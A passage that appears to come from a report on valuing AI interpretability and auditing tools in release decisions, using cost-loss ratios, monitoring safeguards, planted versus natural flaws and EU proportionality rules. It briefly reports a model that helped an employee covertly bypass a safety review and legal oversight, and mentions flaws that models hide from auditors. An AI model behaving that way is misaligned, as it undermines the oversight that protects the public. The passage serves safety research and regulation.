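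Guo and colleagues' worst-case analysis is stricter. They score decisions with V-shaped scoring rules, each with a kink at the probability where the decision-maker switches actions. When the kink, μ, is at or below one half, catching a flaw earns one point more than missing it, and a false alarm loses μ/(1 − μ) points. This is net benefit with μ in place of t. As with a Murphy diagram, a signal that does at least as well as another at every kink is at least as good for every decision-maker. If neither signal does, the researcher can compare their lowest values across the kinks.

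The choice of range for α can decide which tool has the higher minimum V. If α could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20, the lowest V is 0.33 for Tool A and zero for Tool B. If it could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40, the lowest V is zero for Tool A and 0.37 for Tool B. Two teams that disagree about the losses could each choose a range that favours their preferred tool, so they should agree on the range before they see the results.

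If the loss has no upper limit, α falls to zero and any tool that ever misses a flaw becomes worthless. Under the model, the best decision is then never to release anything. Someone who rejects this conclusion must accept some probability of a flaw, however small, and that probability is their α. If α is one in a thousand, for example, Tool A is still no use to them at a base rate of 5%.

### Partial protection and other safeguards

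Holding back a model doesn't stop harm from the developer's internal use of it. If half the harm would come from that use, Richardson's adjustment for partial protection doubles α. For a developer whose α was 0.05, this lowers Tool A's V from 0.70 to 0.59.

Other safeguards have a similar effect. Anthropic separately assesses how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Suppose a developer with α = 0.005 adds monitors that prevent 90% of the harm a flawed model would do. This cuts L to a tenth and raises α to 0.05. Tool A, which was worthless before, now provides 70% of the savings of a perfect tool. But if even better monitors raised α to 0.5, the developer should release every model, even those the tool flags, so Tool A would be worthless again.

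### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the developer needs a table of losses instead of a single ratio. In this invented example, the loss from holding a model back is one unit. Restricting the model causes a fifth of that loss and prevents 80% of the harm.

| | Harmless model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 20 |
| Restrict | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 |

At a base rate of 5%, the best policy without a tool is to restrict every model, for a total loss equivalent to 400 holds per 1,000 models. With Tool A, the best policy is to hold the flagged models and release the rest, which lowers the loss to 335. A perfect tool would lower it to 50, so Tool A achieves 65 of a possible reduction of 350, or 19%. When restricting models was not an option, Tool A achieved 70% of the possible reduction. A researcher who ignored that option would greatly overestimate the tool's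 value.

When a team must choose which fault to repair, the value of information also depends on how many repairs the team can make. In an example from Zhang and Esposito, one of two possible faults is present and will cause a loss of 10 unless it is repaired, and each repair costs 1. A team with time for only one repair gains 4 on average by guessing and 9 by knowing which fault is present, so the information is worth 5. A team with time for both repairs gains 8 without the information and 9 with it, so the information is worth 1.

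### One-off decisions

A developer may release only a few major models and be unable to recover from one disastrous mistake, so the average result over many releases may be a poor guide. One remedy is to break the decision into smaller ones that the developer can reverse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for a company called RobotCorp. The company first decides whether it is confident enough in its ability to control the risk to keep investing in safety controls and evidence, and it decides on deployment at a later review. If it stops the safety work and that was a mistake, it can restart the work.

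A developer can similarly release a model to a few hundred users before releasing it to everyone, and estimate a separate α for each stage. This works only if the early stages limit the harm, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

If the decision can't be divided, the developer can use the lower threshold that Richardson recommends for risk-averse people. A regulator that oversees many developers has more reason to use averages, except for a loss that could affect everyone at once.

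### Planted and natural flaws

The estimate of H depends on which flaws are used, and a tool that finds planted flaws may not find natural ones. Researchers can plant flaws by several methods, estimate H for each and use the lowest figure. With activation oracles, the success rate was about 60% lower on distilled model organisms than on the originals. If Tool A's hit rate fell in the same proportion, from 0.80 to 0.32, its V at α = o = 0.05 would fall from 0.70 to 0.22.

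Another remedy is to add natural behaviour whose causes researchers have confirmed by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE pipeline found that a model had helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review and legal oversight, and traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". The pipeline tests each suspected cause by rerunning the model on an edited prompt, so the results don't depend on the investigator's skill. Other models can also do the investigating for less than a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus. But CHIVE finds these behaviours because they appear in ordinary responses, so a tool's hit rate on them may still be a poor guide to how well it finds flaws that a model hides.

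Estimates also go out of date. In Zhang and Esposito's study, after about five weeks (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks) without new ratings, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen after a software update. An interpretability tool's H and F could change when a developer trains a new model, so the developer would have to repeat at least some of the audits.

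### Whose costs count

The developer pays much of the cost of a delay, while the public may bear most of the harm from a flawed release. The developer's cost-loss ratio can therefore be very different from the ratio for everyone combined. Suppose a hold costs the developer $10 million and would-be users another $10 million, and a flawed release does $400 million of harm, of which the developer pays $20 million. The cost-loss ratio α is then 0.05 (20/400) for everyone combined and 0.5 (10/20) for the developer alone.

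At a base rate of 5%, Tool A offers society 70% of the savings of a perfect tool. But only 30% of the models it flags are flawed, so a developer who considered only its own costs would release every flagged model, and the tool would save society nothing. Making the tool more accurate might help, but so might changing the developer's costs. If the developer had to pay for more than about 8.4% of the harm, instead of 5%, it would be in its interest to act on the flags. For its ratio of harm costs to delay costs to match society's, it would have to pay for half the harm, because it bears half the cost of a delay.

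A value curve should therefore state whose losses it includes. A developer's estimate of α may be right for predicting what the developer will do, but a regulator should use the ratio for everyone affected. The regulator should count both the harm and what users lose when a harmless model is released late.

### Weighing information against burden

Evaluations place a burden on developers. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators' measures to be proportionate. According to Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a proportionate evaluation must meet three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning it provides enough information about the risk; necessary, meaning no equally effective evaluation is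 less burdensome; and balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably isn't dangerous, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

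Interpretability tools can score badly on burden because Mougan and colleagues count access to sensitive parts of a model as intrusive. If auditors could find the same flaws just by questioning the model, a tool that needed access to its activations would fail the test of necessity. AuditBench suggests that questioning could be enough in some cases, since its most successful tools were better ways of questioning the target model. A tool that needs activations would be easier to justify for flaws that questioning can't reveal.

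Mougan and colleagues measure an evaluation's effectiveness by how much information it gives about a risk, but that information may not improve a decision. An audit that lowers the estimated probability of a flaw from 10% to 8.6% is informative, but a developer with α = 0.05 would withhold the model either way. A value curve could help with the balancing test by expressing the benefit in the same units as the burden. Mougan and colleagues expect that test to require normative judgement as well as science, and someone would still have to choose α when using a value curve.

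They would also weigh the burden relative to the provider's size and capacity, and consider how far its constraints are self-inflicted. Considering self-inflicted constraints is helpful when a developer sets a tight launch date and then complains that an audit would delay it. Allowing for size is harder to defend when the risks are severe, because a small company's flawed model can harm the public as much as a large company's. The precautionary principle, which is also binding in EU law, partly answers this objection. According to Mougan and colleagues, it weighs considerably in favour of continuing the evaluations until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate.
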